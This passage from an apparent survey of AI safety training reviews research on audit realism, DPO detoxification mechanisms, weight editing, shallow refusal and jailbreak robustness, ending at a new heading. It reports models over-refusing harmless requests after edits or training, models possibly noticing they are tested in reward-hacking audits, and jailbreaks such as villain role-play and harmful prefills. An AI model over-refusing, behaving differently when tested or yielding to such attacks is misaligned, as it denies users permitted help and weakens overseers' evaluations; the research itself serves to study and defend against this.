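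Audits are usually easy to recognise. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, compared Petri transcripts with real ones and recorded how often a judge found the audit more realistic. For audits of reward hacking this happened 4.6% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. Giving the auditor system messages, tools and code from real deployments raised the figure to 32.8%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that more natural wording is not enough, and traces the remaining difference to the harmful scenarios and the odd structure of the conversations. The harmful scenarios are difficult to remove, because an auditor can hardly test for harmful behaviour without creating an opportunity for it.

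Developers continue to rely on such audits. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic. In Kissane and colleagues' experiment, greater realism did not significantly change how often the models cheated, which is mildly reassuring. But even in the improved audits, the judge preferred the real transcript about two times out of three, so the models may still have had many clues that they were being tested.

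## Toxic language

Toxic language covers insults, slurs, threats and obscenity. Chen and colleagues judged their ten repairs by the repaired models' behaviour. For toxicity, several teams have also compared a model's internals before and after DPO, so there is some evidence about what the training changed as well as how far the change generalised.

### What DPO changed in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, an old model with 24 layers. They concentrated on the MLP in each layer, which contains 4,096 units called neurons. Neuron i has two vectors of weights, a key k_i and a value v_i, and the MLP's output is

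MLP(h) = Σ m_i v_i, where m_i = g(k_i · h)

Here h is the incoming activation vector, and g is a fixed function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into negative numbers close to zero. The key determines when the neuron responds, and the neuron then adds the value to the residual stream. Multiplying a value vector by the model's output matrix shows which words the neuron makes more likely.

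To find neurons that promote toxicity, the team trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments labelled as toxic or not. It classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Some promoted swear words, and others promoted words like "delusional" and "hypocritical".

The team tested whether the vectors affected toxicity by subtracting them, one at a time, from the last layer's activations while GPT-2 completed 1,199 prompts known to bring out very toxic text. An automated detector scored the toxicity of the completions from 0 to 1. Subtracting one of the most toxic value vectors reduced the average score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction reduced it to 0.245.

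DPO did slightly better, at 0.208. Lee and colleagues set the strength of each subtraction so that GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, would be about the same as after DPO, so the comparison is fair on that one measure of side effects. But the two methods were not independent, because both relied on the same probe. The DPO data consisted of 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences, and the team produced the toxic half by using the probe to push GPT-2 towards toxicity. Preference data from people might have led to a different internal change.

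The training barely changed the model's weights, including those of the toxic neurons. Each set of weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original (1 means the same direction). The training instead changed the input to the toxic neurons. Suppose k · h for a toxic neuron is 2 before training, so g gives about 1.95 and the layer adds nearly twice the toxic value vector. If the earlier layers now produce a slightly different h that makes k · h equal to −1, g gives about −0.16 and the neuron adds almost nothing toxic. Lee and colleagues found a fairly consistent shift of this kind, which they call an offset, between the activations of the original and trained models on the same prompts.

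The offset came from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors moved in the opposite direction to the offset, but they still contributed to it because most neurons are inactive at any moment, and g gives an inactive neuron a small negative strength, which flips the sign of its contribution. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes stayed small and widely spread because DPO penalises departures from the starting model.

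There is also a mathematical reason to expect something like an offset. *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that the difference in log-probability between a preferred next token and a rejected one equals h · (e₊ − e₋), where h is the final activation vector and e₊ and e₋ are the two tokens' rows in the output matrix. The most direct way to increase the difference for any one pair is therefore to move h along a fixed direction. Different pairs give different directions, so treating the whole effect of DPO as one such shift is an approximation.

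Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had routed GPT-2's activations around the toxic neurons without removing them. To test this, they multiplied the keys of just seven toxic neurons in the trained model by 10. The toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO, while perplexity hardly changed. This shows that the model still had the capacity for toxic text, but not that an ordinary user could bring it out, because the test required changing the weights. The same multiplication might also make the original GPT-2 more toxic, so the close match with the old score is not evidence that multiplying the keys exactly reversed the training.

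### How much the toxic neurons explain

If DPO only avoids toxic neurons, removing them might be more thorough. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) proposes a similar edit that removes directions instead of neurons. The paper derives an expression for the first step of DPO training and finds that this step removes toxic directions from the weights, but noisily, because each training pair also differs in irrelevant ways. The edit estimates these directions from many pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, discards the strongest one because it mostly reflects what all text has in common, and projects the next few out of the weights. Arditi and colleagues edited weights in the same way to remove refusal, but they removed only one direction.

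Later work has made the toxic neurons look less important. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) trained four models with DPO and measured the neurons' share of the effect by activation patching, which means copying activations from one model into another. They set the 256 most toxic neurons in each pre-DPO model to their average post-DPO activations and changed nothing else. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, far less than would be expected if DPO worked by damping these neurons. The share was largest in GPT-2, the model that Lee and colleagues had studied.

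The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. A little over half moved the activations away from the toxic direction and the others moved them towards it, and the net shift produced the improvement. Some of the helpful neurons had value vectors pointing away from toxicity, and DPO made these more active.

Yang and colleagues then imitated this pattern without training. They took the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the toxicity probe, positively or negatively, and changed each one's activation by 1% in whichever direction makes the output less toxic. The table compares this edit with DPO. F1 measures the word overlap between a model's continuation of a Wikipedia sentence and the real continuation, so a drop suggests worse text.

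| Model | Share of DPO's effect due to 256 toxic neurons | Toxicity: untrained | Toxicity: DPO | Toxicity: edit | F1: DPO | F1: edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 23.9% | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1% | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.221 | 0.196 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.5% | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.216 | 0.228 | 0.210 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.125 | 0.223 | 0.202 |

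Yang and colleagues say that the edit outperforms DPO. Its toxicity is lower than DPO's in three of the four models and equal in the fourth, but its F1 is lower in all four. They also chose 55% by comparing results on the same prompts used for the reported scores, so those scores do not come from a held-out test.

An edit that damps the toxic neurons only as much as DPO did would therefore achieve little, especially in the larger models. A stronger edit could achieve more. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, subtracting a single value vector produced 60% of DPO's reduction (0.148 out of 0.245), because they pushed much harder along that direction than DPO does. The low shares reflect how DPO works and don't limit what an edit to the same neurons can achieve.

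Yang and colleagues also warn that safety may be easy to undo when it depends on small shifts spread widely across the network, since a small disturbance anywhere could weaken it. The conjecture is reasonable, but their experiments measured how DPO reduces toxicity, not how easily the toxicity returns.

### From English to other languages

All of this testing was in English. A harder test is whether training on English examples also makes a model less toxic in other languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used the English preference pairs from Lee and colleagues' study to train six multilingual models with DPO. They tested the models in 17 languages, with about 1,000 prompts that professionals had translated or written for a particular language. Each model wrote 25 short continuations per prompt, and the team recorded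 how often at least one was toxic.

For mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the average across the 17 languages fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. The other five models also improved a lot, though the larger ones improved less. Llama-3-8B went from 64.2% to 20.1%, and Aya-23-8B from 56.8% to 23.2%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to having changed less than 2% of the larger models' parameters in training. But the training also raised perplexity in every model and made the larger models' text less varied.

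The researchers' explanation is that the models use the same neurons for toxicity in different languages. Starting from an English probe, they identified 36 neurons in mGPT that both promoted toxic words and responded to toxic English prompts. Many of these neurons' value vectors promoted words with similar meanings in several languages, and toxic prompts in other languages also activated the neurons. After DPO, the activations were lower in every language. The researchers also lowered the 36 activations directly, without DPO training. This targeted edit, though located using English text, reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032.

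Li and colleagues also say that DPO generalised because it suppressed these neurons. Their experiment shows that strong suppression is enough to reduce toxicity, but not that DPO works mainly this way, and Yang and colleagues' later results make that doubtful. Yang and colleagues did not patch mGPT, so the neurons' share of DPO's effect in that model is unknown.

Separate evidence supports the broader idea that the languages share representations. Li and colleagues measured how well mGPT's activations could match a sentence with its English translation. Toxicity fell more in languages with better matches, with a correlation of 0.73. It fell most in Spanish, Italian and other languages close to English, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. mGPT's training data also contained less text in those four languages than in the others.

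*Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) reports something similar for supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate good answers). Training on a small part of the data transferred well to other languages, especially where the model represented the languages similarly, but perplexity again got somewhat worse.

This is some of the clearest evidence that safety fine-tuning can generalise to situations missing from its data. But the training and the tests both concerned the same behaviour, toxicity. The languages tested all had a fair amount of text online, because the automated detector did not support the rest. Li and colleagues did not examine insults specific to one culture. They note that earlier studies found much weaker transfer between languages when models were trained to refuse malicious instructions.

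### Editing one layer from one example

In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took Lee and colleagues' result as a reason to edit the weights, since unfamiliar prompts might reactivate the toxic parts of a model if DPO leaves them in place. The paper uses "toxic" more broadly, for any unsafe answer, including instructions for committing a crime.

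The SafeEdit benchmark combines 540 harmful questions in nine categories, such as illegal activity, privacy and physical harm, with 48 attack prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. One attack has the model play a villain who explains his plan in detail. After an edit based on one question inside one attack, SafeEdit tests the model on four other inputs: the same question alone, the same question in a new attack, a new question in the same attack, and a new question in a new attack. A classifier labels each answer as safe or unsafe.

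The editing method, Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring (DINM), needs one harmful prompt with a safe and an unsafe answer. It runs both answers through the model and compares their activations layer by layer. The layer where they are furthest apart becomes the "toxic layer":

ℓ_toxic = argmax over ℓ of ‖h_ℓ(safe) − h_ℓ(unsafe)‖

DINM then takes ten steps of gradient descent on only the matrix that holds the value vectors in that layer's MLP. The loss combines a term that falls as the safe answer becomes more likely with a KL divergence that discourages changes to the model's answer to an ordinary question. DINM also adds a sentence to every user's prompt, telling the model to give a correct answer if the request is reasonable. The method is close to fine-tuning, since the activations determine only which matrix to change and gradient descent determines its new values.

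The toxic layer was the last of the 32 in every test case for Mistral-7B, and nearly always the 29th or 30th for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Activation vectors tend to get longer in later layers, so a plain distance between the vectors for two answers will favour late layers regardless of what the answers are about. Still, the choice of layer affected safety in Mistral, where editing the last layer gave 97% safe answers on average, compared with 68% to 78% for edits to layers 1, 15 and 31.

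Wang and colleagues compared DINM with supervised fine-tuning and DPO on a test set that shared no text with the examples used for any of the methods. The figures for safe answers below come from prompts where both the question and the attack were new.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat: safe answers | Llama-2-7B-Chat: trivia score | Mistral-7B: safe answers | Mistral-7B: trivia score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
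| No change | 47.4% | 55.2 | 45.6% | 51.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.7% | 54.6 | 82.5% | 10.3 |
| DPO | 77.3% | 50.1 | 91.9% | 6.1 |
| DINM | 87.4% | 51.6 | 94.5% | 42.9 |

These were impressive results in 2024 for an edit based on one example, but the comparison between methods was unfair. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO destroyed most of Mistral's ability to answer trivia questions, which suggests that the training settings were far too aggressive. A developer would have used milder settings and accepted a somewhat lower safety score.

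Much of DINM's improvement also came from the sentence it adds to each prompt. On Wang and colleagues' main test set, again with both question and attack new, the unmodified Llama-2 gave safe answers 21% of the time. The edit alone raised this to 52%, the sentence alone to 55%, and the two together to 78%. For Mistral, the edit alone gave 61% and the sentence alone 75%. Wang and colleagues do not list the sentence as part of the supervised or DPO baselines. If those baselines ran without it, the comparison with DINM is unfair to them.

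DINM also seemed to generalise between categories. After an edit based on an offensive prompt, for example, Llama-2 gave safe answers to more than 70% of the prompts in each of the other eight categories, counting only prompts that had succeeded against the unedited model. For Mistral, the figure was above 95% for every pair of categories. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because different kinds of harm arise in the same part of the model. Another possible explanation is that the edited model refuses too much. They mention that it often declined ordinary questions, such as which city hosts the International Criminal Court, and that it tended to repeat itself.

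Wang and colleagues also argued that DINM removes toxicity permanently, whereas DPO and supervised fine-tuning only steer activations away from it. As evidence, they report that DINM reduced the toxicity of the edited weights, as measured by a probe, by 2.72% and did not shift the activations entering them. The second result was inevitable, because DINM changes only one matrix and, for the same text, cannot affect anything the model computes before reaching it. A 2.72% reduction is also hard to describe as removal. Wang and colleagues present the mechanism as a hypothesis. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the claim and advises careful checks on benign tasks.

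### Later tests of the edit

DINM has done poorly on such checks. *Adaptive Detoxification* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested it on newer chat models and added a test that SafeEdit lacked. This test gave the original and edited models the same harmless requests and scored how similar their answers were in meaning, with 100 being identical. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DINM produced safe answers to 99.4% of the unseen harmful prompts, but its similarity score was only 3.9 and fluency fell from 7.89 to 1.20. The trivia score dropped by less than 2 points, so a developer relying on the original benchmark's tests of general ability would have missed most of the damage. Harmless requests are a better test of whether an edit changes answers it should leave alone, because they resemble the editing example more than trivia questions do. The damage was smaller on Mistral-7B-Instruct, with a similarity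 score of 66, but DINM gave safe answers to only 74% of the unseen harmful prompts on that model.

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* that many of the edited models' supposedly safe answers were a word or phrase repeated over and over, such as "Car. Car. Car." A safety classifier labels these answers safe because they contain nothing harmful. Dong and colleagues call this pseudo-detoxification, and they found that stronger edits reduced unsafe answers but made repetition more common. The problem appeared with the same learning rate and number of steps that Wang and colleagues had used for Llama-2. Some of DINM's apparent generalisation in 2024 may therefore have come from an overall breakdown in the model's writing, since repetitive text of this kind passes a safety test in any category.

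Dong and colleagues also tried edits in nine languages and edits for several unsafe behaviours at once. The edits became less effective as the number of behaviours grew, and they worked across languages only for certain combinations of model and method. English DPO looks more reliable, since it helped in all six models that Li and colleagues trained, but it had thousands of examples and only had to make continuations less toxic, while each edit had one example and had to withstand an attack.

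Lu and colleagues' remedy, ToxEdit, keeps the original matrix and edits a copy. A classifier checks the activations at an earlier stage, and only prompts it flags as harmful pass through the edited copy. On Llama-3, ToxEdit gave safe answers to 98.6% of unseen harmful prompts and raised the similarity score on harmless ones to 95. When the team removed the classifier and sent every prompt through the edited matrix, the similarity score fell to 6.7. This suggests that the edit itself was as indiscriminate as DINM and that nearly all of ToxEdit's selectivity came from the classifier.

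The method then works only against attacks that the classifier recognises, because any attack it misses goes through the original matrix, where the edit has no effect. The classifier was trained on 6,000 labelled prompts. When Lu and colleagues trained it only on plain harmful questions, without attack prompts, the share of safe answers on tests with both a new question and a new attack fell from 98.7% to 74.4%.

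## Harmful requests

Most chat models refuse to give harmful information, such as instructions for breaking into a house. Refusal is harder to teach than clean language because the model has to work out what the user is asking for. A request to design a bomb and a question about the history of bombs both mention bombs, but the model should refuse only the first. People also try to get round refusals with jailbreaks, so researchers report an attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer.

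### A small change that acts on unsafe prompts

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built an artificial language so that they could decide exactly which requests counted as unsafe. Each prompt combined task tokens, which act like verbs such as "design", with text tokens, which act like the verb's object. Each task token stood for a fixed one-to-one mapping of the vocabulary, and the correct answer was the text with that mapping applied. Only the combination of task and text made a prompt unsafe, just as "design" is unsafe with "a bomb" but not with "a bicycle". The team taught a small transformer to carry out the tasks, then trained it to answer unsafe prompts with a special "null" token. The three training methods were imitation, DPO and unlearning, which here means imitating good answers while making bad ones less likely.

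They then subtracted the weights of an MLP matrix before safety training from its weights afterwards. The difference, ΔW, acts on an incoming activation vector a as

ΔW a = Σ σ_i (v_i · a) u_i

where each v_i is a direction in the input, u_i is the direction that the matrix writes in response, and σ_i is a strength. A few of these terms did most of the work. Unsafe prompts had a sizeable component along the main v_i, while for safe prompts it was close to zero. The directions u_i were also nearly at right angles to anything the original matrix could write. Suppose the largest term has σ = 2. An unsafe prompt with v · a = 0.5 then receives an extra vector of length 1, and a safe prompt with v · a = 0.02 receives one of length 0.04, which later layers will hardly register.

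This change is selective, and the team confirmed that it affects behaviour by testing a larger version of it. When they added ΔW to the original weights with a multiplier above 1, the model trained by imitation resisted attacks better and did as well as before on safe prompts. Some neurons had also specialised in unsafe inputs. The activations for unsafe prompts came to vary mainly along one direction, which fits Arditi and colleagues' finding that refusal depends largely on a single direction.

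The same selectivity explains why the safety training fails against some attacks. Attack success rates against the DPO-trained model ranged from 31.5% to 97.2% depending on the type of attack, and successful attack prompts had activations much like those of safe prompts. ΔW therefore barely affected these activations, and the model carried out the task as usual. In one test, the prompts used task tokens that were left out of the safety training but had the same functions as tokens that were included. The model had learned what the omitted tokens meant, but refusal did not reliably generalise to them.

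Jain and colleagues examined only successful attacks, and prompts that the model fails to refuse are bound to look like safe ones somewhere inside it. Their analysis describes the failure well but doesn't explain why the change in the weights takes effect on some unfamiliar prompts and not others. They found similar clusters of safe and unsafe prompts in Llama-2 and Llama-3, but for those models they compared the pretrained version with the chat version, so the difference includes the effects of all the instruction training as well as the safety training.

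### Safety in the first few tokens

An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

The DPO loss depends only on the total change in each response's log-probability, so a large change at the first token lowers it as much as small changes spread over a hundred tokens. For refusals, the first token is also the easiest place to make a change, since an answer that begins "I cannot" will usually continue as a refusal.

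Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that existing chat models had mostly learned to refuse by changing only the first few words of their answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. The team then started the answers of the raw version of Llama-2, which has had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot", and its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The same words reduced Gemma-7B's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal, so safety training only needed to make them start one.

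The team also measured how far each chat model's token probabilities had moved from the raw model's on a set of harmful answers. The KL divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for the rest. As a result, the chat models often failed to recover once an answer had started badly, and their rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as the bad opening got longer. Further training also removed the protection easily. In one fine-tuning test, six steps of gradient descent raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

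According to Qi and colleagues, ordinary training does not teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers do not start to help with a crime and then change their minds. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse at once almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets no practice at stopping halfway. Qi and colleagues therefore added training examples that begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. They report that this moved the model's probabilities at later tokens further from those of the raw model, and that it often made the model more robust to several common attacks. They also designed a fine-tuning loss that limits how much the model's probabilities for the first tokens can change, which helped a model keep its safety training during further fine-tuning.

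The order of the training data may matter as well. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains on the data in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version was 2.7 times as strong at suppressing unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 of the answer. The measurement used 200 rejected answers from the same distribution as the training data, so it covers only familiar kinds of request.

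A model may also recognise harm late in an answer without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at various points within an answer, and trained probes on the activations there. These probes separated harmful from harmless answers much more clearly than probes on the answer's own tokens, and the separation improved as the answer went on. This suggests that the ability to refuse deep into an answer could help with unfamiliar requests. A strangely worded prompt may look harmless at first, as in the synthetic study, but the answer will give more and more evidence of what the request was about, and a model that can still refuse at the fiftieth token can use that evidence.

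### Preference training on other people's tests

A more direct test of generalisation is whether a model refuses harmful requests from datasets it wasn't trained on. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained four models on about 27,000 pairs of answers from one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and tested them on four others. Do-Not-Answer contains requests that a safe model should decline, HarmBench covers many categories of harmful behaviour, HH-RLHF has prompts that people wrote to draw out unsafe answers, and Salad Bench uses more complicated phrasing. None of the models had previously had safety training with RLHF.

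CompassDPO is a variant of DPO designed to handle the mislabelled pairs found in any preference dataset. The team found that a small share of the pairs comes to dominate each update as DPO training proceeds. Their method makes two corrections. For a few pairs that strongly contradict what the model has learned so far, it replaces the loss ℓ with (1 − w)ℓ + wℓ′, where ℓ′ is the loss with the two answers swapped and w is between 0 and 1. It then lowers the largest losses in each batch part of the way to a threshold, so that hard examples still contribute to the update but don't dominate it.

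The table shows attack success rates in per cent. Each figure is an unweighted average over two automated judges and, in the columns for other datasets, over the four benchmarks. Liu and colleagues report slightly different averages, apparently because they give larger benchmarks more weight.

| Model | No preference training: other datasets | DPO: own test set | DPO: other datasets | CompassDPO: own test set | CompassDPO: other datasets |
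|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 49.9 | 38.2 | 38.1 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.8 | 8.7 | 7.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9 | 20.5 | 22.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.9 | 13.9 | 14.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both methods did about as well on the other datasets as on the test portion of their own. Preference training on harmful requests therefore generalises well from one dataset to another, whatever its success on the first. However, all four benchmarks are fixed lists of prompts that nobody adapted to the model under test, so they are easier to defend against than an attacker who can try many variations.

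CompassDPO's advantage over plain DPO is less certain than it looks in the table. Every method ran for one epoch (a single pass through the data) with the same learning rate and β, and plain DPO might have done better with stronger settings. An earlier variant, Dr.DPO, came close to CompassDPO on the larger models, with an average of 1.5% on the other datasets for Llama-3-8B. The external benchmarks were also not fully held out. Liu and colleagues chose the length of the warm-up period before the first correction partly from an average that included all four, although most settings they tried gave similar results. CompassDPO helped most clearly when they reversed 30% of the training labels for Pythia. One judge found unsafe answers to 69% of test prompts after DPO and 22% after CompassDPO.

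The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. On HarmBench, one judge labelled 87.5% of the raw Llama-3-8B's answers unsafe and the other 23.5%. The two mostly agree on which methods are better, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

### Perfect training scores and no refusals

A Brazilian project was much less successful. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three attempts to teach refusal with DPO to a Portuguese-language model of 1.7 billion parameters, two of them on the model's first generation. In one attempt, the team paired the model's own harmful answers with good refusals. By the end of training, the model ranked the refusal above the harmful answer in nearly every pair. Yet it refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests, and its answers had not changed even on prompts from the training data.

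This can happen because the DPO loss compares two finished answers, while a user sees only what the model writes from scratch. The average margin in the training log was 1.03, with β = 0.1. If the team used the usual definition, the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities had changed by 10.3, making the refusal about 30,000 times more likely relative to the harmful answer. The refusal's own reward was 0.85, so its probability had risen by a factor of about 5,000. But if the model originally gave a particular refusal a probability of one in a trillion, 5,000 times that is still only one in 200 million.

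Menezes and colleagues attribute the failure to the first token. Training can make the later words of a refusal much more probable without making the model any more likely to begin one. This model seems to have learned everything about a refusal except its opening, which is the opposite of the failure in Qi and colleagues' chat models, which had learned little beyond the opening.

The result is a good reason to check what a model writes, but it is weak evidence against DPO itself. Seeing no refusals in 16 prompts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true refusal rate of up to 17%. The team also ran only two rounds of this experiment, and one was too short and gentle to have any effect. A third attempt, which trained the newer model on about 28,000 pairs from other sources, did not make it safe either. Pythia-2.8B also responded weakly to DPO in Liu and colleagues' tests, but Llama-3.2-3B,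 which is not much bigger, improved greatly.

Imitation worked where DPO had failed. The Manacá team trained the newer model on 1,539 refusals mixed with ordinary answers, and its refusal rate on 218 held-out harmful requests rose from about 1–3% to 97.2%. The team read the six answers that their automatic check had not counted as refusals and found only one that was really harmful. By contrast, when Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate the preferred answers in their dataset, its average attack success rate on the four other benchmarks rose from 24% to 63%. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Manacá examples were all proper refusals, whereas a preferred answer in a preference dataset only has to be safer than the alternative and may still be unsafe.

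### Training on activations

Two other kinds of training fall between safety fine-tuning and targeted edits, because they work on activations as well as on the text of answers. Both are meant to protect a model against attacks its developers have not foreseen.

Representation rerouting, also called circuit breakers, trains a model on a set of harmful exchanges and a set of ordinary ones. A frozen copy of the model supplies the original activations, h₀, and the model in training produces h. For harmful exchanges, the loss is max(0, cos(h, h₀)), where cos is the cosine similarity. This loss reaches zero once the new activations are at right angles to the original ones. For ordinary exchanges, the loss is the distance ‖h − h₀‖, which keeps the activations close to the originals. After training, a harmful answer should break down partway through, because the activations that would have produced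 it now point in a different direction. The training does not specify what the model should write instead, so the result may be nonsense rather than a refusal.

Latent adversarial training alternates between two steps. With the weights held fixed, the training program looks for a disturbance δ to the activations, within a set limit on its length, that makes unsafe answers as likely as possible. It then adjusts the weights so that the model gives a safe answer in spite of the disturbance, usually with a second loss on ordinary prompts to protect the model's other abilities. Written as one objective, this is

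min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, δ)

where θ stands for the weights, L is the loss on safe answers and ε is the limit.

The argument for both methods is that attacks with very different wording may produce similar activations, so developers can target the activations without having to collect the wordings. However, the attacks that succeeded in Jain and colleagues' study had activations close to those of harmless prompts. The *Any-Depth Alignment* results are more encouraging because the probes detected harm more easily as the answer got longer, and representation rerouting also acts on the answer's activations. Both methods still depend on the developer's choice of harmful examples, which may not cover an unfamiliar kind of harm.

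### Editing the components behind refusal

Steer2Edit, by Sun and colleagues, strengthens refusal without any training. It first computes a refusal vector v for each layer by contrasting the model's refusals of harmful requests with its helpful answers to harmless ones. It then identifies which individual MLP neurons and attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer) already contribute to that vector.

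For component i, with weights W_i and average input μ_i, the score

g_i = cos(v, W_i μ_i)

is positive if the component usually pushes towards refusal and negative if it pushes away. The size of the edit to that component is

λ_i = sign(g_i) · max(|g_i| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

where ρ limits the total amount of editing and α controls how many components are left alone. With ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, which are typical of the values the team used for Llama-2, any component with a score between −0.16 and 0.16 stays as it is, and one with a score of 0.2 gets λ = 0.04/0.04 = 1. The change to the weights is λ_i v̂ k̂ᵀ, where v̂ is v scaled to length 1 and k̂ points along W_iᵀv. Because of this choice of k̂, the edit adds most when the component was already writing strongly along v, and little on other inputs. The team derived each of these steps from an explicit objective, so the calculation needs no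 gradient descent, though they still searched for good values of ρ and α.

The edited models were tested with two automated attacks, one much stronger than the other. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 49.9% of the attack prompts on average before the edit and 88.2% after it. The improvement was largest for the stronger attack, where refusals rose from 29.8% to 81.2%. Because the tests measured refusals rather than the absence of harmful text, the empty repetition that had made some detoxified models look safe did not count as success. Editing a single layer with a method designed for updating facts raised the average by only 0.4 percentage points.

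For safety, nearly all the useful changes were in a small number of attention heads, most of them in later layers. Jain and colleagues had focused on the MLPs and found a change there that acts on unsafe prompts. The two results are compatible, because the place where training stores a change need not be the place where an edit works best. They suggest that refusal may not be confined to one kind of component.

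None of the prompts in these tests had been used to compute the vector. But Sun and colleagues chose ρ and α by the refusal rate on a validation set, apparently with the same two attacks. The results therefore show generalisation to new prompts, but probably not to new kinds of attack. The same approach worked on other models, but it reduced their performance on ordinary tasks by very different amounts. Llama-2-7B-Chat's average score on three tests of arithmetic, programming and common sense fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. Llama-2-70B-Chat reached a refusal rate of 97.0%, but its score on ordinary tasks fell from 51.8% to 35.7%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also takes images, reached a refusal rate of 98.2% and lost less than one point on ordinary tasks.

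### Refusing harmless requests

OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, includes a set of about 1,000 harmless prompts that look suspicious enough for cautious models to refuse. Sun and colleagues ran it on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was already notably cautious.

| Change to Llama-2-7B-Chat | Attack prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 60.1% |
| Steering, moderate strength | 60.5% | 65.8% |
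| Steering, high strength | 80.1% | 76.0% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.1% | 66.4% |

Steer2Edit stopped far more attacks than moderate steering, with about the same number of unnecessary refusals. This is good evidence that the choice of components matters and that the edit does more than make the model generally more likely to refuse. However, the starting point is poor, since a model that refuses two thirds of these harmless prompts still needs a lot of work before it is pleasant to use.

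Fine-tuning had a worse trade-off in the same study, but the comparison was unequal. Fine-tuning all the weights on the refusals used to compute the refusal vector made the models refuse more attacks, but also many harmless requests. Scores on ordinary tasks dropped sharply, especially for Mistral-7B. Rank-1 LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a very small addition to each matrix, had almost no effect. Both baselines were trained only on refusals, whereas the vector was computed from refusals and helpful answers to harmless questions, so the edit also used information about when not to refuse. The study did not include a DPO baseline.

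The Manacá experiments show how much the missing examples can matter. Menezes and colleagues kept the same 1,539 refusals and varied the share of general material in the training mix. With 10% general material, the model refused 32.4% of harmless requests. With 50%, it refused 5.9%, but its refusal rate on harmful requests also fell, from 100% to 87.5%. These figures come from only 34 harmless and 16 harmful prompts, with one training run per mix, so the best proportion is unclear, but the drop in over-refusal is too large to dismiss. In a larger test, the final model, trained on about 48% general material, refused 9.2% of 184 harmless requests. This model did about as well as before on most ordinary tasks, but its score for following precise instructions fell from 27.8% to 22.2%. Chen and colleagues' repairs had the same side effect.

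Preference training has the same problem. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B refused many of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in OR-Bench after every kind of preference training they tested. CompassDPO made the model refuse more of these prompts than plain DPO did, though fewer than Dr.DPO, so part of CompassDPO's lower attack success rate probably reflects greater general caution. When they dropped the hardest training pairs instead of reducing their weight, a few safety scores improved slightly, but the model refused more harmless requests and did worse on tests of knowledge and conversation. Some of the pairs that looked like noise had apparently helped the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

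Steer2Edit therefore has a clear advantage over steering and over fine-tuning on a small set of refusals. Nobody has yet compared it, on the same model and examples, with the kind of mixed training the Manacá team used. Such a comparison should also include safety fine-tuning combined with an edit, which gave Chen and colleagues' agents their best jailbreak results.

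## Bias in hiring decisions

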